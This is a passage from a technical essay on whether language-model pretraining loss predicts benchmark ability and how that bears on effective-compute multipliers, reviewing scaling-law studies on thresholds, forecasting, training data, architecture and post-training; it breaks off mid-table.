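Loss on the right answer falls at every step. The largest drop, between checkpoints 1 and 2, doesn't change whether the model answers correctly, while a smaller one turns a wrong answer into a right one. At checkpoint 4 the model gives the right answer more probability than at any earlier checkpoint but still gets the question wrong. Du and colleagues point out that Xia and colleagues saw a similar pattern in real training runs, where right and wrong options both became more probable and their probabilities diverged only near the end.

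This helps explain why the same benchmark can look smooth to some researchers and abrupt to others. In *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024) trained 528 models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, 88 on each of six text collections. Following a 2024 paper by Schaeffer and colleagues, they measured only the loss on the right answer, including on MMLU questions. That loss fell smoothly as pretraining loss fell, with no sign of emergence. Du and colleagues' small models, by contrast, scored at chance on MMLU. Both results can be correct, because a model may learn the style of exam answers long before it can tell right answers from wrong ones.

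The question format also affects how large a model must be before task scores show progress. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between two formats. In ranked classification, the model never sees the list of options. Researchers calculate its loss on the text of each possible answer and take the answer with the lowest loss as its choice. In the multiple-choice format, the prompt lists all the options and the model has to give a letter. Bhagia and colleagues report that models can't answer by letter until they have several billion parameters, while ranked classification shows progress in much smaller models.

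Du and colleagues' discussion of options A to D suggests that they scored the option letters rather than the text of the answers. If so, part of the threshold they found on the exams may reflect when models learn to connect a letter with an answer. This can't fully explain the threshold, because performance on RACE, which has a similar format, improved from the start, and GSM8K has no options. Du and colleagues attribute the difference between RACE and MMLU to difficulty, since RACE supplies an article that contains the answers.

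### Forecasting scores in two steps

Developers want to know how a large model will score before they pay to train it. The usual method predicts the model's loss from the planned size of the run, then converts that loss into a score. Meta did this for Llama 3. According to Bhagia and colleagues, it used training compute to predict the model's loss on the correct answers to ARC-Challenge, a benchmark of difficult school science questions, and then used that loss to predict accuracy.

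Bhagia and colleagues applied the method to eight tasks and two target models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and the other with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion tokens. They trained a "ladder" of 16 small models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, using the same architecture and data as the targets. Training the ladder took less than 1% of the compute used for the two targets.

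In step one, they fitted Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, with new constants for each task, to the task loss $L_{\text{task}}$, which is the loss on the right answers in bits per byte. In step two, they converted task loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{a}{1 + e^{-k(L_{\text{task}} - L_0)}} + b$$

The curve is flat near chance when loss is high, steep in the middle, and flat again near 100%. Its four constants ($a$, $b$, $k$ and $L_0$) were fitted separately for each task, using about 1,400 checkpoints. The points from ladder models of different sizes tended to fall on one curve, a pattern Du and colleagues had also found.

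The forecasts missed by about 4 percentage points on average, but the errors varied widely between tasks. The table gives each error as a percentage of the actual score.

| Task | Error for the 7-billion model | Error for the 13-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| PIQA | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| HellaSwag | 1.4% | 2.5% |
| Social IQa | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| CommonsenseQA | 4.2% | 4.7% |
| ARC-Easy | 9.4% | 11.4% |
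| OpenBookQA | 10.6% | 7.8% |
| ARC-Challenge | 16.9% | 17.5% |

Noise explains some of the variation. OpenBookQA has only 500 questions, so a score of 40% has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. Over the last ten checkpoints of the largest ladder model, accuracy on OpenBookQA had a standard deviation of 2.5% of its average, compared with 0.3% for the task loss. On MMLU, which has about 14,000 questions, both were about 0.3%. Accuracy can therefore be much noisier than loss on small tests, but it isn't always noisier. Predictions of accuracy from loss also tended to be worse for tasks whose loss fluctuated more between checkpoints.

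The MMLU forecast is consistent with Du and colleagues' threshold because Bhagia and colleagues used ranked classification. They also say that accuracy in the multiple-choice format is harder to extrapolate from their small models.

Bhagia and colleagues also tried replacing the task loss with the loss on ordinary web text from C4, which is closer to what effective-compute estimates use. This worked surprisingly well on some tasks. For the larger target model, the prediction error on ARC-Easy fell from 11.4% to 1.9%, but the error on MMLU rose from 0.7% to 5.0%. They suggest that the web text may resemble some of the tasks, and they warn that the substitution may work less well in other fields.

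### Skipping the loss

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue that forecasters can do without the loss. They ran 130 experiments at Apple, with models of up to 17 billion parameters, and predicted accuracy directly from compute. First they rescaled multiple-choice scores so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1. If $Q$ is the rescaled accuracy and the ratio of training tokens to parameters is fixed, their law is

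$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

with separate constants for each benchmark. This also gives an S-shaped curve.

Krajewski and colleagues fitted a direct law, which predicts task scores without first predicting loss, to runs of up to $6 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP and tested it on larger ones. In their comparison, the direct law was off by 1.5 percentage points on average, and two methods that predict loss first were off by 4.4 and 4.7. They attribute the gap to compounding errors, since a small error in the predicted loss can become a large one in the score.

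Bhagia and colleagues had found the opposite, with an average error of over 30 points when they predicted accuracy in a single step from model size and data. How far each group extrapolated may explain much of this difference. The largest runs that Krajewski and colleagues predicted used 6.7 times the compute of the largest they had fitted, while Bhagia and colleagues' targets used roughly 80 and 200 times the compute of their largest ladder run. Bhagia and colleagues also varied the ratio of training tokens to parameters, which Krajewski and colleagues kept fixed for their main law. The newer result from Krajewski and colleagues therefore shows that the intermediate loss is unnecessary over short distances, but doesn't show that it can be skipped when forecasting from very small models.

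Neither method solves the problem of thresholds. Krajewski and colleagues fitted their law only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. They report that extrapolation becomes reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differs between tasks. Scores at chance show hardly any trend to extrapolate.

### Averages over many tasks

Gadre and colleagues avoided much of the noise by predicting an average. They trained 104 models on three collections of web text and related the average error rate to the loss on C4:

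$$\text{error} = \epsilon - k e^{-\gamma L}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the error rate at very high loss, and $k$ and $\gamma$ determine how fast the error falls as loss decreases. Runs that together used a twentieth of the compute of a model with 6.9 billion parameters were enough to predict that model's average error almost exactly. Predictions for single tasks were much less accurate.

| Training text | Average of 17 tasks | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag |
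|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.14% | 29% | 15% | 17% | 80% |
| RedPajama | 0.05% | 5% | 14% | 8% | 26% |
| RefinedWeb | 2.94% | 26% | 17% | 2% | 82% |

*Relative error in the predicted error rate of the 6.9-billion-parameter model.*

The near-perfect averages are probably partly luck. When Gadre and colleagues left the largest fitted model out of the calculation, the relative error for RedPajama rose from 0.05% to 10.64%.

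Gadre and colleagues also chose their tasks in a way that favours smooth results. They started with 46 and kept the 17 on which at least one model with 154 million parameters scored 10 points or more above chance. This is a reasonable way to exclude noise, but it also removes any ability that appears only in larger models. Lourie and colleagues later found that only 18 of 46 tasks improved smoothly with loss. Gadre and colleagues report, however, that adding tasks near chance, such as MMLU, does not invalidate their results.

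An average score can rise smoothly even when the scores on individual tasks jump. Suppose the average covers 17 abilities, and the score for each jumps from 0% to 100% at a different level of loss, with the levels evenly spaced. The average then rises in steps of about 6 points, and a smooth curve will fit it well. But a developer who knows only the average can't tell which ability a model will gain next. If one of the 17 is the ability to find security flaws in software, the average is of little use for predicting when a model will gain it.

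### What this means for compute multipliers

Loss still ranks models correctly when a task has a threshold at a fixed loss. In Du and colleagues' formula, a model with lower loss never scores below one with higher loss, though the two may tie at chance. At losses below the threshold, where scores rise above chance, a multiplier calculated from scores would therefore agree with one calculated from loss.

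However, the same multiplier can produce no new ability at one scale and a large gain at another. Take method A from the earlier example, whose loss is $1.7 + (C/10^{20})^{-0.05}$, and a new method with a constant multiplier of 3. Suppose scores on an exam stay at 25% until loss falls to 2.4, then rise 5 points for every further drop of 0.01 nats.

| Compute (FLOP) | Loss, old method | Loss, new method | Score, old method | Score, new method |
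|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{22}$ | 2.494 | 2.452 | 25% | 25% |
| $10^{23}$ | 2.408 | 2.370 | 25% | 40% |
| $10^{24}$ | 2.331 | 2.297 | 60% | 76% |

The new method is equivalent to tripling the compute in every row. It makes no difference to the exam score at $10^{22}$ FLOP, but at $10^{23}$ the model trained with the old method scores at chance and the one trained with the new method scores above it. Someone who tested both methods only at $10^{22}$ FLOP could measure the multiplier correctly and still not foresee the gap at $10^{23}$.

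Equal multiples of effective compute can also produce unequal gains in accuracy without a threshold. Suppose that $\alpha$ is 0.2 in Krajewski and colleagues' law and a model has a rescaled accuracy of 1%. Six successive tenfold increases in effective compute would then raise that accuracy to 5%, 16%, 31%, 48%, 63% and 75%, with gains ranging from about 4 to about 17 points.

Nor does a task that improves faster as loss falls necessarily improve faster with compute. Brandfonbrener and colleagues relate a model's loss on a task, $L_1$, to its pretraining loss, $L_0$, by

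$$L_1 \approx K(L_0 - E_0)^{\kappa} + E_1$$

where $E_0$ and $E_1$ are the floors. For downstream tasks, $\kappa$ was often below 1, which means that each further drop in pretraining loss improves the task loss by more than the last. But each drop also takes more compute. If $K$ is 1 and $\kappa$ is 0.5, tripling method A's compute at $10^{22}$ FLOP lowers the task loss by 0.024 nats, while tripling it at $10^{25}$ FLOP lowers it by only 0.020. The returns to loss increase while the returns to effective compute diminish.

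If developers knew the loss threshold for an ability in advance, they could use a scaling law to estimate the compute a given method needs to reach it. But Du and colleagues found their threshold only by training models past it. They conclude that extrapolating from models with higher loss can't predict every ability of models with lower loss, and they caution that further thresholds may not exist at larger scales.

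All of this assumes that loss is sufficient to predict task scores, which can fail when the training data changes. When Krajewski and colleagues trained models on C4 alone instead of their mixture of web text, code and mathematics, the models still improved predictably on eight general tasks but scored at chance on code and mathematics, even with budgets of up to $6 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP.

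## Whether models with equal loss are equally capable

When Du and colleagues tested whether models with equal loss perform equally well, they varied only model size and the amount of text. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) compared more than 6,000 checkpoints, also varying the architecture, the tokenizer, the training text and the settings of the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training). Changing the training text had a large effect on how well a model with a given loss did on downstream tasks. The other changes had little or no effect.

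### Changing one part of the method at a time

Mayilvahanan and colleagues began with a reference setup, such as a Llama model trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. As the model trains, its loss falls on both general text and downstream tasks, and plotting one loss against the other gives a curve. They then changed one part of the setup, trained new models from scratch and checked whether these fell on the same curve. If they do, the functions $g_A$ and $g_B$, which convert loss into task results for the old and new methods, are the same, and a compute multiplier measured by loss also holds for the tasks.

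The curves followed the power law that Brandfonbrener and colleagues had found for a single architecture. That law includes the lowest losses a model can reach, on general text and on the task, with a given training text. This may explain why the training text matters more than the architecture. Changing the architecture leaves these limits roughly the same, though one architecture may need less compute to approach them, while changing the training text changes the limits themselves.

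| What changed | Settings compared | Effect on the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | FineWeb-Edu, C4, The Pile | Substantial |
| Tokenizer | Vocabularies of about 50,000 and 128,000 tokens | Minor |
| Architecture | Llama, GPT, Mamba | Limited |
| Model size | Various depths and widths | Negligible |
| Context length | 1,024 to 3,076 tokens | Negligible |
| Optimizer settings | Two learning rates, two schedules, two weight decays | Negligible |

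The architecture result is the most surprising. Llama and GPT are transformers, which compare each token with earlier ones. Mamba is a state-space model, which reads text in order and keeps a running summary of fixed size. If such different designs get the same task results at the same loss, then loss is a reliable measure of capability for much of what effective compute is supposed to cover.

However, Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured task results by loss on the right answer rather than accuracy. As the example with two answer options showed, a model can give the right answer more probability and still prefer a wrong one. One of their Mamba models never beat chance on ARC-Challenge, yet its loss on the right answers followed the power law as closely as on any other task. Equal task loss is therefore weaker evidence of equal capability than equal exam scores.

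The agreement between architectures is also less exact than the graphs suggest. Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared Llama and Mamba models of about 420 million parameters after 8 billion tokens of training:

| Training text | Model | Average loss on five general texts | Average loss on five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 |
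| The Pile | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 |

Two Llama models, one trained on FineWeb-Edu and the other on C4, have the same average loss on general text, but the difference in training text causes a large gap of 0.74 between their task losses. Llama and Mamba models trained on the same text, either The Pile or C4, perform almost equally on the tasks.

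When trained on FineWeb-Edu, Mamba's task loss is 0.16 lower than Llama's, although Llama is slightly better at predicting general text. Both have a loss of 2.90 on held-out text from FineWeb-Edu. This gap is small compared with 0.74, but it is half the improvement Llama made on these tasks when it grew from 365 to 417 million parameters. A slightly smaller pair of models shows a similar gap (0.18), so the gap is probably not due to chance in a single run.

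Small gaps between curves can matter because compute multipliers are so sensitive to loss. On the invented curve used earlier, a difference of 0.02 nats at $10^{22}$ FLOP is equivalent to about 1.7 times the compute. Two curves 0.02 nats apart would look identical on a graph of a whole training run.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues go too far when they argue that other architectures are unlikely to change the result because Llama, GPT and Mamba represent the main designs in use. Their comparison doesn't include mixture-of-experts models, and they name two possible exceptions themselves. Some public models that use the same parameters for reading and predicting tokens didn't fit the curve, and Saunshi and colleagues found in 2024 that starting with a shallow model and adding layers during training changes how loss relates to accuracy.

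### Repeated and paraphrased text

A second test supports sufficiency for a different kind of change, the reuse of training text when developers run short of new text. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) trained models with 14 to 600 million parameters on samples of the Dolma-3 corpus. Some models saw each document once, some saw it many times, and some also learned from paraphrases that another language model had written as questions, tables or FAQs.

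Qin and colleagues use loss to convert these extra tokens into new ones, much as effective compute uses loss to convert better methods into compute. If $D$ is the number of new tokens and $D'$ the number of repeated or paraphrased ones, the effective amount of data is

$$D_{\text{eff}} = D + \eta D'$$

where $\eta$ is the value of one extra token relative to a new one. To find it, they ask how many new tokens would have given the same loss. The value of $\eta$ falls as the extra text accumulates, so there is a limit to how far repetition or paraphrasing can stretch a corpus.

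They then checked whether this conversion also holds for abilities. They plotted accuracy on five tests, including HellaSwag and RACE, against validation loss. For tests too hard for such small models, such as GSM8K, they plotted the loss on the right answers instead. On every task, runs with repeated text and runs with paraphrases fell on the same curve. An extra token worth half a new one for loss was therefore worth about half a new one for these tasks too.

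Qin and colleagues conclude that validation loss is a "sufficient statistic" for capability regardless of training settings. Their experiments support this for one corpus, Dolma-3, which supplied both the validation text and all the documents they paraphrased. They didn't compare models trained on different sources, the comparison in which Mayilvahanan and colleagues found the large effect.

### Architectures and optimizers that break the pattern

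*Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022), which predates both of these papers, gives evidence that pretraining loss alone does not determine capability. It describes three cases in which models with the same pretraining loss performed differently on downstream tasks. Models that kept training after their loss had stopped falling did better than earlier checkpoints, models trained with standard algorithms did better than models trained with a deliberately adversarial one, and larger models did better than smaller ones.

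Despite the apparent contradiction, the last case can be compatible with Du and colleagues' finding that size made no difference at equal loss. The differences in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* appeared mainly when the loss was close to its lowest possible value, and most of Du and colleagues' models were probably well above that. Near that value, loss can hardly fall any further, so it can't reflect other changes still happening inside the model.

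Two models exactly at the floor would assign the same probabilities to every token of ordinary text, but they could still differ on inputs unlike that text, or in how much they gain from further training. These differences may matter more as large models approach the floor. That would make the multiplier less reliable in the range where small differences in loss are equivalent to the most compute.

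Mixture-of-experts models may be a more practical exception. According to *Mixture of Parrots* (2024), adding experts improves memorisation more than reasoning. This is plausible because extra experts add parameters for storing facts but don't add steps of calculation for each token. Such a model could match an ordinary transformer's loss by predicting names and dates better and reasoning worse. Gundlach and colleagues included a factor of two for mixture-of-experts designs in their total. If the gain is mainly in memory, that factor is too high for reasoning and too low for recalling facts.

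The depth of a network may have a similar effect. Chen and Wei (2026), in *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, compared two models with 3 billion parameters and the same 250 billion tokens of training text. One had 512 narrow layers and the other 128 wide ones. The wide model had the lower training loss, but the two had almost the same average score on 14 tests:

| Test | Deep model | Wide model |
|---|---|---|
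| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 38.1 | 35.3 |
| MMLU (exams in English) | 52.9 | 51.5 |
| C-Eval (exams in Chinese) | 61.4 | 57.8 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a scene) | 64.9 | 65.9 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 67.0 | 68.3 |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 63.5 | 65.5 |
| Average of 14 tests | 52.3 | 52.2 |

Chen and Wei suggest that depth helps with complex reasoning. If so, a multiplier measured by loss would undervalue deeper designs for mathematics. But the wide model scored higher on eight of the 14 tests, and the deep model trained with twice the wide one's peak learning rate, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth. In another run with the same learning rate as the wide model, the deep model scored 31.1 on GSM8K and 48.1 on MMLU, both below the wide model's scores. The learning rate therefore affected these scores more than the difference in shape did.

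They report a second mismatch that is harder to dismiss. Keel, their own design, changes where the network rescales its internal signals and how strongly each layer's input carries over to the next. At the lowest of three learning rates, Keel had a slightly higher training loss than the standard design but a better average score, 50.5 against 49.5. It led by 2.3 points on MMLU, which has about 14,000 questions, so chance would rarely produce a gap that large between two models of equal ability.

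Most of Keel's advantage came from four multiple-choice tests: MMLU, C-Eval, a second Chinese exam benchmark and CommonsenseQA. Keel was slightly behind on the other ten tests combined. Bhagia and colleagues found that models learn to answer by letter fairly late in training, so Keel may have learned the answer format sooner without knowing much more.

Chen and Wei also trained the deep standard model on four times as much text, which raised its average score from 49.4 to 58.7. At that rate, a one-point advantage is equivalent to roughly 16% more compute. The true figure is probably higher, because some of the rise must have come from the longer run's final stage, which was intended to improve reasoning and coding. Keel's multiplier at this learning rate was therefore slightly below 1 by loss and at least 1.16 by average score.

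Changing the optimizer can cause similar mismatches. *Nexus* (2026) describes a modified optimizer that gives nearly the same pretraining loss as the original but better downstream results, in models with up to 2.3 billion non-embedding parameters. Mayilvahanan and colleagues varied the settings of a standard optimizer and left open whether a new kind could behave differently, so this result doesn't contradict theirs. However, *Nexus* highlights differences in loss only when they exceed 0.01 nats, and models whose losses are within that margin may still differ in effective compute.

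### Telling real differences from noise

A test with few questions can't show whether two similar models are equally capable. If a model answers about half of 1,300 questions correctly, its score has a standard error of 1.4 points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 2 points, or somewhat less if both models answer the same questions. Researchers would need around 20,000 questions to detect a true difference of one point with reasonable confidence, and most of the benchmarks in these studies have far fewer.

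In *Muon Meets Mamba*, Battalov, Kramin and colleagues (2026) compared AdamW, a standard optimizer, with Muon, a newer one that adjusts each matrix of parameters as a whole. They trained a Mamba-2 model with 130 million parameters on FineWeb-Edu and other web text. In their best setup, Muon updated only one group of matrices and AdamW updated everything else. On a budget of 1 billion tokens, this setup reached the final loss of AdamW alone after about 580 million, a multiplier of 1.7 when matching downwards.

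Battalov and colleagues then trained both versions on 50 billion tokens and tested them on seven tasks. The version trained with Muon had a loss of 2.885, against 2.903 with AdamW, a gap of 0.017 nats. Its average score was 42.0%, against 41.7%, and it scored higher on four tasks and lower on three. The team concludes that loss and accuracy "decouple" at this size.

The result is too imprecise to support that conclusion. The standard errors they report for each task imply a standard error of about 0.7 points for the difference between the two averages, so Muon's true effect could be anything from a small decline to a gain of more than a point. A loss gap of 0.017 nats should also produce only a small gain, which could easily be lost in the noise. AdamW's loss fell by 0.248 nats when the training text grew from 2.6 to 50 billion tokens. At the average rate over that range, 0.017 nats corresponds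 to only 23% more text, though the figure would be higher if the curve had flattened by the end.

The one hint of a real difference is on LAMBADA, where AdamW scored 27.6% and Muon 25.5%, with a standard error of 0.6 points each. That gap is about 2.5 times its standard error, but one gap of this size among seven tasks isn't very surprising, and each version had only one training run. When Battalov and colleagues repeated a shorter AdamW run with a different random seed, the two losses had a standard deviation of 0.010 nats, so part of the 0.017-nat gap in loss may also be chance.

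*Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) interprets similar results more cautiously. The experiments tested models with 150 million parameters on ten benchmarks, five of which couldn't distinguish the models at all. On the remaining five, every model that trained on altered versions of the text had a lower loss and a higher average score than the baseline. Among these models, the rankings by loss and by score did not exactly match. The paper concludes that lower loss helps on average and that individual scores are too noisy for a finer ranking.

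Because of noise, the small experiments that found no effect of architecture would have missed a modest one, especially in reasoning, where models of this size score near chance on hard tests. The current evidence is therefore consistent with differences of a point or two between architectures at equal loss, and perhaps larger ones for particular skills. It doesn't suggest that architectures with the same loss usually have very different abilities. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports that models with similar pretraining loss can also differ after fine-tuning, which none of these tests would show.

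### Every training text looks best on its own kind of text

Training text has a much larger effect than any of this, but the effect is harder to measure because the result depends on the validation text. Researchers who change only the architecture can measure loss on held-out text from the corpus that both models learned from. If they change the corpus, they have to choose which text to validate on, and any choice favors one of the models.

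Three Llama models that Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained on different corpora illustrate the problem. Each had 417 million parameters and had seen about 8 billion tokens, so their training compute was nearly equal.

| Loss measured on | Trained on FineWeb-Edu | Trained on The Pile | Trained on C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 2.90 | 3.32 | 3.29 |
| The Pile | 3.89 | 2.75 | 4.05 |
| C4 | 3.66 | 3.71 | 3.17 |
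| RefinedWeb | 3.74 | 3.77 | 3.82 |
| SlimPajama | 3.72 | 3.49 | 3.57 |
| Average of the five texts | 3.58 | 3.41 | 3.58 |
| Average of five tasks | 4.04 | 4.68 | 4.78 |

Each model is best at predicting text from its own corpus. The other two validation texts don't settle which model is better, because the one trained on FineWeb-Edu has the lowest loss on RefinedWeb and the one trained on The Pile has the lowest loss on SlimPajama. Averaging doesn't settle it either. The Pile model has the lowest average loss on general text, but its task loss is 0.64 higher than the FineWeb-Edu model's.

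A developer who replaced C4 with FineWeb-Edu would therefore get a multiplier below 1 when measuring loss on C4, above 1 on FineWeb-Edu, and 1 when averaging over the five texts.

Task loss doesn't consistently favor one model either. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu has a lower average task loss than the one trained on C4, but over 80% of the difference comes from MMLU, where its loss on the right answers is 2.24, compared with 5.33 for the C4 model. Part of the MMLU gap may reflect familiarity with the form of exam answers, which educational web pages are likely to contain. On HellaSwag and on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, the C4 model has a slightly lower task loss.

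Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, found the same dependence for accuracy. They reanalysed models that Gadre and colleagues had trained on C4 and on RedPajama, a corpus that includes code. They plotted scores against loss on two validation sets, C4 and a collection of code in 100 programming languages.

| Task | Loss measured on C4 | Loss measured on code |
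|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (continuing a scene) | No difference between the two corpora | C4 looks much better |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | RedPajama looks better | C4 looks better |

The models and their scores are the same in both columns, but the ranking changes because matching on loss pairs up different models. C4 contains very little code, so a model trained on it predicts code worse than its general ability would suggest. To match the code loss of a weak RedPajama model, a C4 model has to be much stronger in other ways, so it scores higher on questions about ordinary English.

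In one of these four cases, equal loss did mean equal ability despite different training texts. When loss was measured on C4, both sets of models followed the same curve on HellaSwag. Equal loss can therefore mean equal ability for one combination of validation text and task but not for another. Someone who tested only this combination might have concluded that the choice of training text doesn't matter.

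Lourie and colleagues also classified all 46 tasks in Gadre and colleagues' data by how scores changed as loss fell. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 tasks, or 39%. On the other 28, scores fell, changed direction, jumped suddenly, showed no trend or were too noisy to interpret.

This figure is only sometimes relevant to sufficiency. A sudden jump is compatible with sufficiency if all methods jump at the same loss. Even a score that falls as loss improves could be the same function of loss for every method. A multiplier calculated from that score would be misleading because the score is a poor measure of progress, not because loss is insufficient. The 39% mainly shows that one can't assume a smooth relation for a new task. The reversals between validation texts are the direct evidence that loss is insufficient when the data changes.

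The figure also depends on the experimental setup. Lourie and colleagues compared Gadre and colleagues' results on ten tasks with those of a second research group, which had tested its own models. On CommonsenseQA, scores changed direction in Gadre and colleagues' data but improved smoothly in the second group's. Gadre and colleagues had used fewer answer options, among other differences. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the second group's scores showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of loss.

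### What counts as a compute multiplier for better data

The effect of the validation text on a data multiplier can be approximated with a short formula. Let $s$ be the amount by which the old method's loss falls when the logarithm of compute rises by 1. If a new corpus lowers the loss by $\Delta$ at the same compute, the multiplier $M$ satisfies

$$\ln M \approx \frac{\Delta}{s}$$

Now suppose that a fraction $w$ of the validation tokens comes from text X and the rest from text Y. The total improvement is the weighted average of the improvements on the two texts. If $s$ is the same for both, the multipliers combine as

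$$M \approx M_X^{\,w}\, M_Y^{\,1-w}$$

For example, imagine that a developer replaces news articles in the training text with mathematics. The change is worth 8 times the compute for predicting mathematics, but only half for predicting news. The overall multiplier then depends on the mixture:

| Share of mathematics in the validation text | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5 |
| 25% | 1 |
| 50% | 2 |
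| 75% | 4 |
| 100% | 8 |

Each of the five numbers correctly measures prediction on its own mixture. Measuring loss more precisely won't determine which number to use, because the right mixture depends on which abilities one cares about.

More compute may not make up for missing data, in which case the multiplier is undefined. Brandfonbrener and colleagues trained models on web text and measured their loss on code. As the models got better at predicting web text, each further improvement helped less with code. When they extrapolated this trend to the lowest loss that training on web text could reach, the predicted loss on code was still well above that of models trained on code. If the old method uses only web text and the new one adds code, the old method may never match the new one on code, however much compute it uses.

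Changing the training data can have as large an effect as changing the architecture. Qin and colleagues cite two earlier studies of training on rephrased web pages. Maini and colleagues found that rephrasing made pretraining about 3 times as fast, and Kang and colleagues reported a speedup of 5 to 10 times when about 30% of the training text was rephrased. These speedups would count as compute multipliers, but both depend on how the researchers determined that two models performed equally well.

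Effective-compute estimates may also depend on which compute is counted, as with distillation. In their own experiments, Qin and colleagues did not count the compute used to write the paraphrases, which came from a model with 1.7 billion parameters. For their model with 30 million parameters, writing a paraphrased token took about 19 times as much compute as training on it, by the usual rule of thumb. Reusing the same paraphrases for many models spreads this compute across them, but a single small run would look far less efficient if it were included.

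It is unclear how much of the recent progress in language models came from better data. Ho and colleagues' statistical fit can't separate the effects of better data from those of better algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same web text, so their experiments excluded data improvements by design. If most progress came from architectures and optimizers, the evidence that models with equal loss are equally capable is fairly reassuring, and a multiplier measured by loss may be a reasonable approximation for many abilities. If much of it came from better data, the same multiplier could be far too high or too low.

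Ho and colleagues base their estimate on loss on Wikipedia and newspaper articles, which may not reflect gains in other abilities. A developer who adds more code and mathematics to the training text may produce a much more useful model without improving its predictions of Wikipedia. The estimate would then show no progress, or even a step backwards. Conversely, a developer who selects web pages that resemble an encyclopaedia would get a large multiplier on Wikipedia but perhaps little gain in programming.

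## Post-training and the move from loss to benchmark indices

Pretraining loss can't measure a finished model's capability, because much of what makes the model useful comes from methods that leave its loss unchanged or raise it. The simplest example is chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Suppose a model solves 20% of six-step arithmetic problems when it has to answer at once, but gets each single step right 95% of the time. If it writes out the steps, it will solve about 74% of the problems ($0.95^6$). Its parameters are the same in both cases, so its loss on any given text is too.

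Reinforcement learning changes a model's parameters to produce good answers, whereas pretraining changes them to predict what people wrote. On a web forum, for example, a correct solution might follow a hard question in 40% of threads, and a joke, a wrong answer or a request for details in the rest. The best predictor gives a correct solution a probability of 40%, for an average loss of 0.67 nats at that point. If reinforcement learning raises the probability to 95%, the model solves more than twice as many problems, but its average loss at the same point rises to 1.82 nats.

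This training would have a compute multiplier below 1 if measured by loss. Ho and colleagues left out post-training, but that omission mattered less for the models they studied, the latest from 2023, than it would now. Epoch AI notes that most leading models now receive post-training for reasoning, and that none of the estimates it reviews fully captures the gains from post-training.

### Whether loss predicts the response to post-training

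Loss would still be a good guide to finished models if it predicted how well a model responds to post-training. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* tests this by varying weight decay, which shrinks a model's parameters slightly at every training step. Developers usually set its strength to 0.1. The experiments used 38 Llama and OLMo models in five groups, and the models within each group differed only in weight decay. The researchers then fine-tuned models from every group on six collections of questions with worked solutions, in mathematics, medicine and other subjects.

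| Model (parameters) | Training tokens per parameter | Weight decay with the lowest loss | Weight decay with the best results after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 (0.5 billion) | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2 (1 billion) | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2 (4 billion) | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2 (1 billion) | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2 (1 billion) | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In four of the five groups, the model with the lowest loss was not the best after fine-tuning. The exception was the largest Llama model, for which the researchers tried only three values.

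Loss and performance after fine-tuning conflict most clearly in the OLMo models trained for longer. The loss was 2.609 nats with a weight decay of 0.1 and 2.706 with 1.0. On the invented loss curve used earlier, that gap corresponds to a 7.7-fold difference in compute. Before fine-tuning, the model with the lower loss also scored higher, averaging 61% on five standard benchmarks against 56% for the other. After fine-tuning on the reasoning problems, the model with the higher loss did noticeably better.

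Models with lower loss still tended to do better after fine-tuning, though no group has enough models to measure the correlation well. The benefit of higher weight decay persisted when the researchers varied the learning rate and batch size in 216 further fine-tuning runs. But the models were fine-tuned to imitate written solutions, and none had more than 4 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning on a large model could give a different result.

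Longer pretraining can cause a similar reversal. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions of OLMo-1B, pretrained on 2.3 trillion and 3 trillion tokens. The longer run takes 30% more compute, and more training normally lowers the loss. But after instruction tuning, the 3-trillion-token model scored over 2% worse on several benchmarks. Springer and colleagues attribute this to parameters becoming more sensitive to any change as pretraining continues. The case is extreme, because 3 trillion tokens is roughly 3,000 per parameter, or 150 times the ratio used for Chinchilla.

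*The Coverage Principle* (Block, 2025) gives a theoretical reason why models with equal loss can respond differently to post-training. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen good answers that the model sometimes produces. Coverage measures how much probability a pretrained model gives to good answers. According to Block, adequate coverage is necessary and sufficient for post-training to succeed, and also for best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers and a selection procedure picks the best.

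Two invented models show how coverage and loss can come apart. Each faces two problems.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
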